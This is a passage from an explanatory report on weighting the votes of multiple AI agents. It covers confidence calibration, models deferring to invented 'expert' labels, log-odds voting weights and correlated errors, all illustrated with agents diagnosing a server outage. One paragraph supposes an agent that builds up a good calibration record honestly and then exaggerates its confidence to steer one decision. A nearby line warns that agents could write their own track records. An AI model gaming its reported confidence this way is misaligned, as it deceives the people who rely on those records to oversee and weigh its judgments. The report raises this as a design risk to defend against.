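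*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) corrects a model's stated confidence using its track record, and updates the correction after every result. The method divides stated confidence into three bands. For each model and band, it keeps a running average of the confidence the model reported and another of how often it was right, with each new result counting for 4%. Dividing accuracy by confidence gives a correction factor. If a model has averaged 90% confidence and 60% accuracy in a band, the factor is 0.67, and the next time it reports 90% confidence, the method lowers that to 60%. When a band has few results, the method relies more on the model's record across all three bands. The band's record and the overall record count equally when the band has 100 results.

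It may seem sensible to make mistakes count for more than successes, in order to punish overconfidence. Armstrong proves that this biases the estimate. If failures move the running average twice as fast as successes, an agent that is right 80% of the time settles at an estimated accuracy of

0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2) = 67%

The correction made a large difference in a test with 18 models on BigCodeBench, a set of hard programming tasks. When one of two models was right and the other wrong, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The correction raised this to 63%. When the models voted on programs, votes weighted by corrected confidence picked a working program on 28% of tasks, compared with 14% for raw confidence. On HumanEval, an easier set, the change in the share of tasks solved was too small to distinguish from chance. Armstrong did not compare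 the corrected vote with the best single model, which might have done better than either vote.

MARGIN depends on finding out which agents were right, including those whose answers the group rejected. When Armstrong updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 30 to 34 percentage points on BigCodeBench. Finding out who was right is easier in the outage, because a technician who confirms the cause can tell which of the four agents identified it correctly.

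The models in these tests never saw their own correction factors. An agent that did might report its confidence honestly on routine outages to build up a good correction factor, then exaggerate to get a particular outcome on one outage. The correction factor would reflect the exaggeration only after several more results.

### Labels such as "expert"

A designer can label an agent an "expert" by writing a sentence in its prompt. The label predicts accuracy only if someone tested the agent before applying it, but language models tend to treat even an unsupported label as strong evidence.

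Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a sentence saying who had chosen a wrong option. When told that "a subject expert" had chosen it, the models switched to that option on 41.1% of the questions they had first answered correctly, compared with 12.5% for "most people". Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 37% of such questions when the choice was attributed to an expert and 1.3% when it was attributed to "another AI assistant". The researchers turned off extended reasoning where they could, but *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that reasoning models were about as susceptible to expert endorsements as other models.

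A made-up track record can work in the same way. Ravikiran and Vohra also credited the wrong option to a source described as "correct 90% of the time". Google's Gemma-4-31B then switched on 58.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly, compared with 1.3% when the stated figure was 20%. Relying on the figure is reasonable if it is true, but the model had no way to check it. GPT-5.4 hardly reacted to the figure, switching on 9.6% of questions when it was 90% and 7.4% when it was 20%. A system that uses track records should therefore store them where agents can't write their own.

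Models also favour human experts over other AI systems. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions along with one answer from a human "domain expert" and the opposite answer from an AI model. The experts were invented and were right exactly as often as the AI model, so the label did not indicate who was correct. The models changed only 7% to 13% of their original answers, depending on the task, but 81% to 95% of those changes were towards the expert. The researchers also measured the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned to the answers. On reading-comprehension questions where the expert was wrong and the AI model was right, seeing the two answers still multiplied Llama's odds on the expert's answer by about 20.

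Agents given real performance data may still misjudge which agent is better informed if they have to interpret the data themselves. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, with the true outcomes. One had been right nine times and the other five. The models rated human experts as more trustworthy when asked directly, but they bet on the algorithm too often, even when it had the worse record. The main tests used models from 2024. Whether or not newer models share these biases, ordinary software can count correct predictions without them.

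### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Sometimes nobody knows the correct answers. If the agents' errors are independent, their accuracy can still be worked out from how often they agree. Consider questions with two possible answers. Two agents agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

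Three agents give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to find all three accuracies if each agent does better than guessing. Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

(2p₁ − 1)² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

so agent 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for agent 2 and 70% for agent 3.

Dawid and Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. It estimates the unknown correct answers together with each agent's pattern of errors. It can start by taking the majority's answers as correct and scoring each agent against them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to agents that scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. As *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes, the method assumes that agents make independent errors, which is doubtful for language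 models with similar training data.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) offers two newer estimators. OW-L looks for the accuracies that best reproduce the agents' observed rates of agreement, much as in the example above. OW-I produces a provisional answer to each question from the votes and the agents' usual patterns of agreement, then scores each agent against those answers. Both use the estimated accuracies to set voting weights. With four models, the two methods scored 90.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 89.3% for a plain majority vote. The best single model scored 91.0%, but nobody could have identified it without the correct answers. On two other datasets, the weighted vote narrowly beat both the plain vote and the best model.

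Shared errors can reverse the result. Suppose agent 1 is right 90% of the time, while agents 2 and 3 are copies of one model that always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. The copies agree with each other on every question and with agent 1 on 66%. The equations then give

(2p₁ − 1)² = (0.32 × 0.32) / 1 = 0.1024

which puts agent 1 at 66% and both copies at 100%. The method has mistaken the best agent for the worst because the copies' agreement looks like evidence that they are right. In the outage, the three agents that read the same release history could make the network agent look unreliable in this way.

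Real models share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate the maximum rate at which two models could both accept the same false claim. The true rate exceeded this estimated maximum for 51 of 78 model pairs on film reviews, but for only 9 of 105 on simple factual statements. Ai and colleagues' estimators still beat a plain vote when related models were included. But on MMLU questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong answer, the estimators were right only 25% of the time, compared with 17% for the plain vote.

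More data on agreement can't solve this. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without assumptions about how models' errors depend on one another, the models' answers alone put no limits on what share of claims is true. The models might give the same mix of answers whether a claim is true or false, and then any share from 0% to 100% would fit the data. The same applies when other models grade whether the network agent's diagnoses are correct. The unknown share is then the network agent's accuracy.

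Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both is wrong about one, so two models that accept both share an error. But this test misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

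Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In the version from *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), an agent scores higher when its answer helps another model predict the remaining agents' answers. But if most of the agents share a mistake, an answer that repeats it may also help predict the others' answers.

The company therefore needs to check some answers itself. *IFRS Compliance Verification* cites earlier research finding that even a few checked answers can improve the estimates substantially. The company should choose the outages at random and include those where all four agents agreed, since checking only disagreements would miss the errors all four share. If technicians inspect 50 unanimous diagnoses and find five wrong, the error rate for all unanimous diagnoses is probably between 4% and 21%.

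## Turning measured accuracy into voting weights

Once the company has estimated how often each agent is right, it has to decide how much more weight to give an agent that is right 90% of the time than one that is right 70% of the time. Weights in proportion to accuracy would give the better agent about 1.3 times as much weight. The most accurate rule gives it 2.6 times as much, if the agents make their mistakes independently.

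### Condorcet's theorem

The case for equal votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his theorem in 1785. He assumed that a group chooses between two options, that each voter is right with the same probability p, and that the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is

the sum, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N, of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

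where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. If each voter is right 60% of the time, three voters are right 64.8% of the time and seven are right 71.0%. At 80% each, the figures are 89.6% and 96.7%. The survey *Jury theorems* separates two conclusions: larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct decision approaches certainty as the group keeps growing. Both depend on p being above one half. If voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the group worse.

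Equal votes are the best rule when voters are equally accurate. Ai and colleagues point out that this supports a plain vote among repeated answers from a single model. It doesn't show how to combine agents of different quality. Independence is also hard to achieve because models with overlapping training data pick up the same biases, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) notes when it applies the theorem to committees of models.

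### Deriving the log-odds rule

Suppose that a cable and an update are equally likely to have caused an outage, and that an agent with accuracy p blames the cable. It would do so with probability p if the cable were at fault and 1 − p if the update were. By Bayes' rule, its vote multiplies the odds on the cable by p/(1 − p). A vote for the update divides the odds by the same amount. If the agents' errors are independent, the company can multiply all these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

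log-odds on the cable = sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over agents that blame the cable − the same sum over agents that blame the update

The cable is the more probable cause whenever this total is above zero. The best rule is therefore a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), called its log-odds weight. No other rule based on the same votes and accuracies can be right more often, because this one picks the more probable option however the agents vote.

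Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived this rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, reached it independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same derivation for groups of language models.

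The rule assumes that both options start out equally likely and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but it is easy to adjust. If updates cause 80% of outages, the cable starts at odds of 1 to 4, so the company subtracts log 4, or 1.39, from the cable's total. If wiping a healthy server is four times as bad as leaving a faulty one running, the company should wipe only when the total in favour of wiping exceeds 1.39. The agents' weights stay the same in both cases.

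Weighting an agent's vote by its overall accuracy also assumes that the agent is equally accurate whichever option is true. Suppose an agent blames the cable in 95% of cable faults but also in 60% of update faults. If the two faults are equally common, its accuracy is 67.5%, which would multiply the odds by about 2.1 for either answer. But its vote for the cable should multiply the odds on the cable by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while its vote for the update should multiply the odds on the update by 0.40/0.05, or 8, because it rarely blames the update when the cable is at fault.

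### How much an expert should count

The table, which uses natural logarithms, shows that weights rise slowly at first and then steeply as accuracy increases. The last column gives the number of 70%-accurate agents that must agree to outvote one agent of the given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Log-odds weight | 70% agents needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
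| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 3 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 6 |

Take an expert that is right 90% of the time and two colleagues that are each right 70% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The colleagues have 1.69 between them, so they can never outvote the expert, and the group is right 90% of the time. A simple majority does worse:

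0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 86.8%

The first term covers the cases where the expert and at least one colleague are right, and the second covers those where both colleagues correctly outvote the expert.

With a third colleague at 70%, the three together have a weight of 2.54, which is enough to outvote the expert if they all agree. The group's accuracy becomes

0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.343 = 91.0%

All three colleagues oppose the expert on only about 6% of questions. When they do, they are right with probability 0.0343/(0.0343 + 0.0243), or 0.585, so following them is only slightly better than following the expert. Adding the third colleague therefore raises accuracy by only one percentage point.

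At these accuracies, the log-odds rule gives the same decisions as a simple majority vote with the expert breaking ties. The group adopts the expert's choice unless every colleague disagrees with it.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that the network agent wins in the outage. If that agent is right 90% of the time and the three that blame the update are each right 70% of the time, they outvote it, as they would with equal votes. It would need an accuracy above 92.7% to win alone. But the three may be less accurate on network faults than they are overall. If their accuracy there is 60%, their combined weight is only 1.22, and the network agent wins with a weight of 2.20. Both calculations treat the three as independent voters, although they read the same release history.

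The winning margin is also useful because it equals the log-odds that the decision is correct. When the three colleagues outvote the expert, the margin is 2.54 − 2.20, or about 0.34, which corresponds to the probability of 0.585. When all four agree, the margin is 4.74, and they are right 99.1% of the time. The company could act at once on the unanimous decision and ask a technician to check the split one.

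Counting weaker agents' votes can make a group more accurate than its best member. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the best two alone, but the log-odds rule is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

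An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its power over the result also depends on the other voters. Shapley and Grofman consider three voters with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%. The best of them should decide alone. If the weakest improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule and raises the group's accuracy from 70% to 71.9%. The weakest voter's weight rises gradually as it improves, but the best voter loses sole control as soon as the other two together outweigh it.

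For the same reason, the weights often don't need to be exact. Two sets of weights produce the same decisions if the same combinations of voters win under both. In the five-member group, the exact rule gives each expert about 5.4 times the weight of a weaker member, but a ratio of 3 produces the same decisions.

### More than two options

Root cause analysis usually involves more than two possible causes. Ai and colleagues extend the rule to K options, assuming that an agent that is wrong is equally likely to pick any of the K − 1 wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets its vote with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1), and comparing this with p gives the weight they call the Optimal Weight:

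weight = log((K − 1)p/(1 − p))

The group chooses the option whose supporters have the largest total weight. With two options, an agent's weight is the ordinary log-odds of its being right. With four, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 3.30, and one that is right 70% of the time has a weight of 1.95. Two 70% agents that agree can therefore outvote one 90% agent when there are four options, but not when there are two, because two mistaken agents are less likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are four. An agent that is right 40% of the time also has a positive weight, 0.69, since guessing among four options would be right only 25% of the time.

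One agent should decide alone only if its weight is at least as large as the combined weight of all the others. If there are two other agents, each 70% accurate, it must be at least 84.5% accurate when there are two options and 94.2% accurate when there are four. Ai and colleagues prove that if no agent meets this condition, the weighted vote is strictly more accurate than any single agent. The proof assumes that the agents' errors are independent and their accuracies are known.

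They simulated 10,000 questions with four independent agents whose accuracies were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%:

| Number of options | Plain vote | Best single agent | Weighted vote with true accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 90.1% | 96.8% |

Weighting adds 6.2 points over a plain vote when there are two options, but only 1.3 when there are ten. When wrong answers are scattered over many options, the right answer tends to get the most votes even without weighting. Real models' wrong answers may be less scattered, since several models can choose the same plausible wrong answer.

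Another complication is that all the agents do worse on hard questions. Ai and colleagues show that the rule can still work if each agent's log-odds weight on a question is its ability score multiplied by how easy the question is. Difficulty then changes every weight by the same factor and doesn't affect which option wins, so weighting by ability is best even if nobody knows how hard each question is. But the margin is no longer a reliable measure of confidence, because it doesn't reflect the difficulty.

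On real data, Ai and colleagues had to estimate the models' accuracies without knowing the correct answers. They formed 16 teams of four models and tested each on three datasets. With OW-L, one of their two estimation methods, the weighted vote beat the plain vote in 47 of the 48 tests. The largest gain came on a task for ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, in which models predicted whether mothers would listen to a health message. Weighting raised the accuracy of a team of three weak models and one stronger one, Microsoft's Phi-4, from 70.1% to 84.3%.

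That team's gain probably came from letting Phi-4 decide alone. Phi-4 appeared in four teams with the weak GPT model, and all four scored 84.3% under the weighted vote, regardless of which Qwen and Llama models they included. A plain vote wastes the most information when a team has one strong agent and the rest are weak.

### When the weights are wrong

When the other method, OW-I, estimated the accuracies for the same team of three weak models and Phi-4, the weighted vote scored 68.5%, slightly below the plain vote. The models' answers and the formula for the weights were the same, so the difference of almost 16 points between the two methods came entirely from the estimated accuracies.

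Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time, so a plain vote is right 78.4% of the time. One of them answers nine out of ten test questions correctly, and the company records its accuracy as 90%. A 70% agent will score nine or better about 15% of the time by luck. The agent now has a weight of 2.20 against a combined 1.69 for the other two, so it decides every vote alone, and the group's accuracy falls to 70%.

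Overestimating the agent's accuracy does no harm until the estimate is high enough for the agent to outvote the other two. At an estimate of 80%, the other two could still have outvoted it together, and the group's accuracy would have stayed at 78.4%. Above 84.5%, the agent decides every vote alone, and the company loses all the benefit of having three agents. Underestimating an expert can also lower the group's accuracy. If an agent is 90% accurate but the company records it as 80%, two colleagues at 70% can outvote it, and the group's accuracy drops from 90% to 86.8%.

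The worst problem arises when an agent has a perfect record on a short test. If it gets ten out of ten, its measured accuracy is 100% and its log-odds weight is infinite. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, explain that no rule based on test results is best for every possible set of true accuracies. For short tests, they analyse a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half. The agent with the perfect record then gets 0.5, and three agents with 70% accuracy can outvote it because each gets 0.2. The drawback is that those three can also outvote an agent that really is right 99% of the time, since it gets only 0.49.

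Another remedy is to treat every accuracy as equally likely before the test. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses this approach to combine AI judges. A judge with c correct answers out of n gets the weight

log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1))

An agent that scored ten out of ten now gets a weight of 2.40, one that scored a hundred out of a hundred gets 4.62, and one with no record gets 0. The agent that scored nine out of ten gets 1.61. If the other two agents have each been right on 70 of 100 outages, their weights add up to 1.66, so together they can still outvote it. This formula is usually better than the raw log-odds weight because it gives more influence to agents that have passed longer tests.

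In theory, the company should keep even its weakest agents. An agent that is right 30% of the time on two-option questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the rule gives it a negative weight and counts its vote for the opposite answer. But the company should be sure that an agent is reliably wrong before giving it a negative weight, since an agent that guesses will get three or fewer out of ten questions right about 17% of the time.

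Li tested this on four datasets in which AI judges chose the better of two responses. After a correction fitted to half of the correct answers, panels that kept every judge produced better probabilities than panels of the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the penalty, which grows as a panel gives less probability to the right answer, was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the best five. Before the correction, dropping weak judges could help the panel pick the right response more often. A company may therefore do better with a small team of good agents until it has enough checked answers to learn how much weight to give each weak agent's vote.

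### Weights from a test the participants write

All these rules need a record of checked answers. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes a way for a group of voters to produce weights from its own knowledge instead. Each participant writes multiple-choice questions about the issue, and others rate them for relevance, clarity, bias, factual correctness and difficulty. Poorly rated questions are removed. Each participant then answers a random selection of questions it neither wrote nor rated, and its score determines the weight of its vote on the issue.

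A correct answer earns one point. With q options per question, a wrong answer costs 1/(q − 1) of a point, so guessing earns nothing on average. Manfredi considers three ways to convert the final score s, the points per question, into a weight. The first uses s itself, with a small positive minimum. The second raises s to a power, which increases or reduces the differences between participants. The third is a version of the log-odds weight that stays finite:

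weight = log((s + ε)/(1 − s + ε))

With ε = 0.01, nobody's weight can exceed 4.6, even with a perfect score.

Manfredi proves that giving larger weights to more accurate voters strengthens the average signal in the vote. If the weights w average 1, then

average of w(2p − 1) = average of (2p − 1) + covariance of w and (2p − 1)

The covariance is positive when more accurate voters get more weight. But a stronger average signal does not guarantee better decisions, because concentrating weight on fewer voters also makes the result noisier. Suppose one agent is right 75% of the time and four are right 70% of the time. Giving all the weight to the best agent raises the weighted average accuracy from 71% to 75%, but lowers the group's accuracy from 85% under a plain majority vote to 75%.

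Manfredi's numerical comparisons, which assume 501 voters answering ten questions each, suggest that weighting helps most when average accuracy is close to 50% and some voters know much more than others. Log-odds weights produced larger gains than using the score directly as the weight. These results come from a mathematical approximation, not from tests given to real voters.

The log-odds version can also give a negative weight to an agent that does far better than guessing. An agent that gets 60% of four-option questions right scores 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47. Because this is below one half, the agent gets a slightly negative weight and its vote counts against the option it chose, even though it may well be right more often than not on the final decision. The company would need to work out how test scores relate to accuracy on real outages, which again requires some outages with known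 causes.

Manfredi leaves out strategic behaviour, such as writing questions that favour one's allies. AI agents could write such questions without any strategy. The three agents that have read the release history might write mostly questions about releases, and the network agent would then do badly because the test doesn't cover the evidence that only it has read.

### Confidence-weighted consensus

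Voting works only when agents choose from a fixed list of answers. For written answers, *Roundtable Policy* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses track records to guide a model that merges several answers into one. Nine models answer practice questions, and a committee of AI graders gives each answer a score from −100 to 100 and a margin of uncertainty. The system averages the scores and margins into a table with an entry for each model on each kind of task. On one class of physics question, GPT-4o scored 85.9 ± 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 scored 67.3 ± 7.6.

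When a new question arrives, the models answer independently. Another model, the aggregator, receives their answers and the table of scores in its prompt and writes a combined answer. It decides how much to rely on each score, without applying the log-odds formula or any other.

On a set of science questions, the combined answers scored 13.0% higher than the average single model. They also beat the best model for each subject in eight of nine subjects, by 1.4 to 6.2 points. The exception was biology, where no model scored above 52 and the combined answer did worse than eight of the nine models. On a second task, writing short research proposals, the combined output scored 11.0% higher than the average model.

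| Method | Gain over average model, science questions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.0% | 4,830 |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 3.7% | 4,830 |
| Discussion | 11.0% | 14,510 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.4% | 15,310 |
| Roundtable Policy | 13.0% | 5,360 |

Roundtable Policy matched the best alternative with about a third as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. The number of tokens largely determines the cost. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the track records. An aggregator can combine good points from several answers, which a vote can't do. Mixture-of-Agents also merges answers, but it keeps no record of which models have done well.

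Yao and colleagues found better evidence for the value of the records when they varied the number of practice rounds used to build the table. With one round of practice questions, the combined answers were worse than those of the average single model. Accuracy improved as they added rounds and was still improving at the largest number they tried. Replacing the aggregator with a weaker model reduced accuracy less than cutting the practice rounds did. A company that builds such a system should therefore spend more on measuring its agents than on finding the most capable model to combine their answers.

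A committee of AI graders made the measurements in the table, and the same kind of committee scored the results. When Yao and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other, smaller models, Roundtable Policy still came first on the science questions under all four. On the research proposals, it came first under two and second to Mixture-of-Agents under the other two. The original graders also ranked the proposals quite differently from one another, so the gain on that task is less certain than on the science questions.

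## Discounting agents that make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule treats every vote as separate evidence. If three agents read the same release history and misread it in the same way, the rule counts one mistake three times. The company therefore needs to know both how often each agent is wrong and how often its agents are wrong together.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose k agents are each right with probability p, and r is the average error correlation between pairs of them. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The share of agents that get a question right varies from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of that share:

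variance = p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For n independent agents the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.4, even a thousand agents have fewer than 2.5 effective votes.

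*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel had

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes

Five judges would have had 1.96, so the other four added almost nothing. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. On 29 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, they also chose the same wrong answer. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

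Some of these "errors" may be defensible, because the sample included, by design, sentences on which people disagree. But the same judges had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where they picked the better of two responses and the correct choice was clearer.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to agree on wrong answers if they share a developer or an architecture, or are similar in size. On one test, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so upgrading every agent in a group may make their remaining mistakes more alike, even as each agent improves.

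Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Among the nine judges, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation may not prevent many shared errors. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

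e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose both models have an error rate of 10%. Lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the less similar model has an error rate of 15%, the shared rate is 4.3%, and the company has gained nothing. In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another measurement method, shared errors rose slightly.

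Shared facts and misconceptions only partly explain why models agree. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35.

The overlap can be even larger on questions about the future. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which gives the three models 1.18 effective votes. It puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people would have 2.14 effective votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.96 among three models that predicted share prices. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about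 as often as one model alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### What a lone dissenter is worth

The 92.7% accuracy that the network agent needed to outweigh three 70% colleagues assumed that the three made independent errors. Correlation lowers that threshold. Suppose that on a share r of questions the three all repeat one answer, which is right 70% of the time, and on the rest they answer independently. Their error correlation is then exactly r. When all three blame the update, they multiply the odds on it by

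(0.7r + 0.343(1 − r)) / (0.3r + 0.027(1 − r))

| Error correlation among the three | Effective votes | Factor by which their agreement multiplies the odds | Accuracy a dissenter needs to outweigh them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 92.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 83.5% |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 78.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 74.5% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 70.0% |

A network agent that is right 80% of the time should therefore lose to three colleagues if they are independent, but narrowly win if their correlation is 0.4. Its log-odds weight is 1.39 in both cases, but its colleagues' combined weight falls from 2.54 to 1.27. The probability of a cable fault is then only 53%, so the company should have someone look at the cable before it acts on either diagnosis.

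The table assumes that the dissenter's errors are independent of the majority's. The network agent's errors are close to independent because only it has read the network logs, although it may share some errors with the others if all four run on the same model. If four copies of a model read the same files and one disagrees, the most likely explanation is random variation, and the dissenter deserves no extra weight.

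### When the best model beats the group

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's lower score to these shared errors.

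Unequal ability probably contributed too, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and the average was about 75%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of what the group knew. Each question had four options, so 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% therefore doesn't show that a better way of choosing among the answers could gain another 14 points.

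Chen (2026) tested this effect directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, using 79 graduate-level science questions. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model got each one right. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong.

A group may also do no better than its best member even when all its members are good. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct, then formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the top five. The best jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best judge, Phi-4, and well within the margin of error. The worst jury scored 88.82%. Each jury costs about three times as much to run as one judge.

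Weighting the votes helps little when errors overlap this much. Weighting each of the nine judges by its accuracy on checked items raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best judge scored 71.8% on that test, but on the other three tests the best judge beat the unweighted vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

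These comparisons flatter the single model somewhat, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between different models can be very useful when their errors are less correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of 674 olympiad maths problems. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 was right 65.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.6% when four models from different developers each solved the problem once and their most common answer was used to choose among the 12 solutions.

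Part of that gain could have come from the other models being better at maths than Qwen, so Liu also compared groups of the same size and average accuracy. Groups of different models still beat repeated runs of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points, though on only 30 problems. Liu attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between models from one family and 0.47 between models from different families.

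In a group of four, lowering the error correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 raises the number of effective votes only from 1.3 to 1.7. Accuracy can improve much more than that, because the formula doesn't account for which wrong answer each model gave, and wrong answers to a maths problem are rarely the same.

This may also explain why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues got such different results. They asked yes-or-no questions, so any two models that were wrong had to give the same answer. They took 25 answers per question from each of five models and tried five ways of combining them, including votes weighted by confidence. None consistently beat a single answer, although some helped on particular datasets. The datasets were small, with 35 to 100 questions each.

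Even when models can give any answer, they may share a misconception. When Liu's four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions. In some of the shared errors, every model had applied the same textbook convention where it didn't fit, such as reporting a quantity in its usual unit. Diagnosing an outage is probably closer to the science questions. There are many possible causes, but a recent update is an obvious one, and several agents may blame it for the same bad reason.

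Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Chen found the same with 15 models of mixed quality. Across all 455 possible groups of three, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. A useful vote therefore requires members that are about equally good and tend to fail on different questions.

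### Measuring shared errors

The company can check whether its agents meet that condition by reusing the outages from its track-record tests and recording which of the four agents fail on each. It should ask the agents to write out the cause rather than pick from a short list, which can hide shared failures. The estimate of effective votes for the nine judges stabilized after about 200 items.

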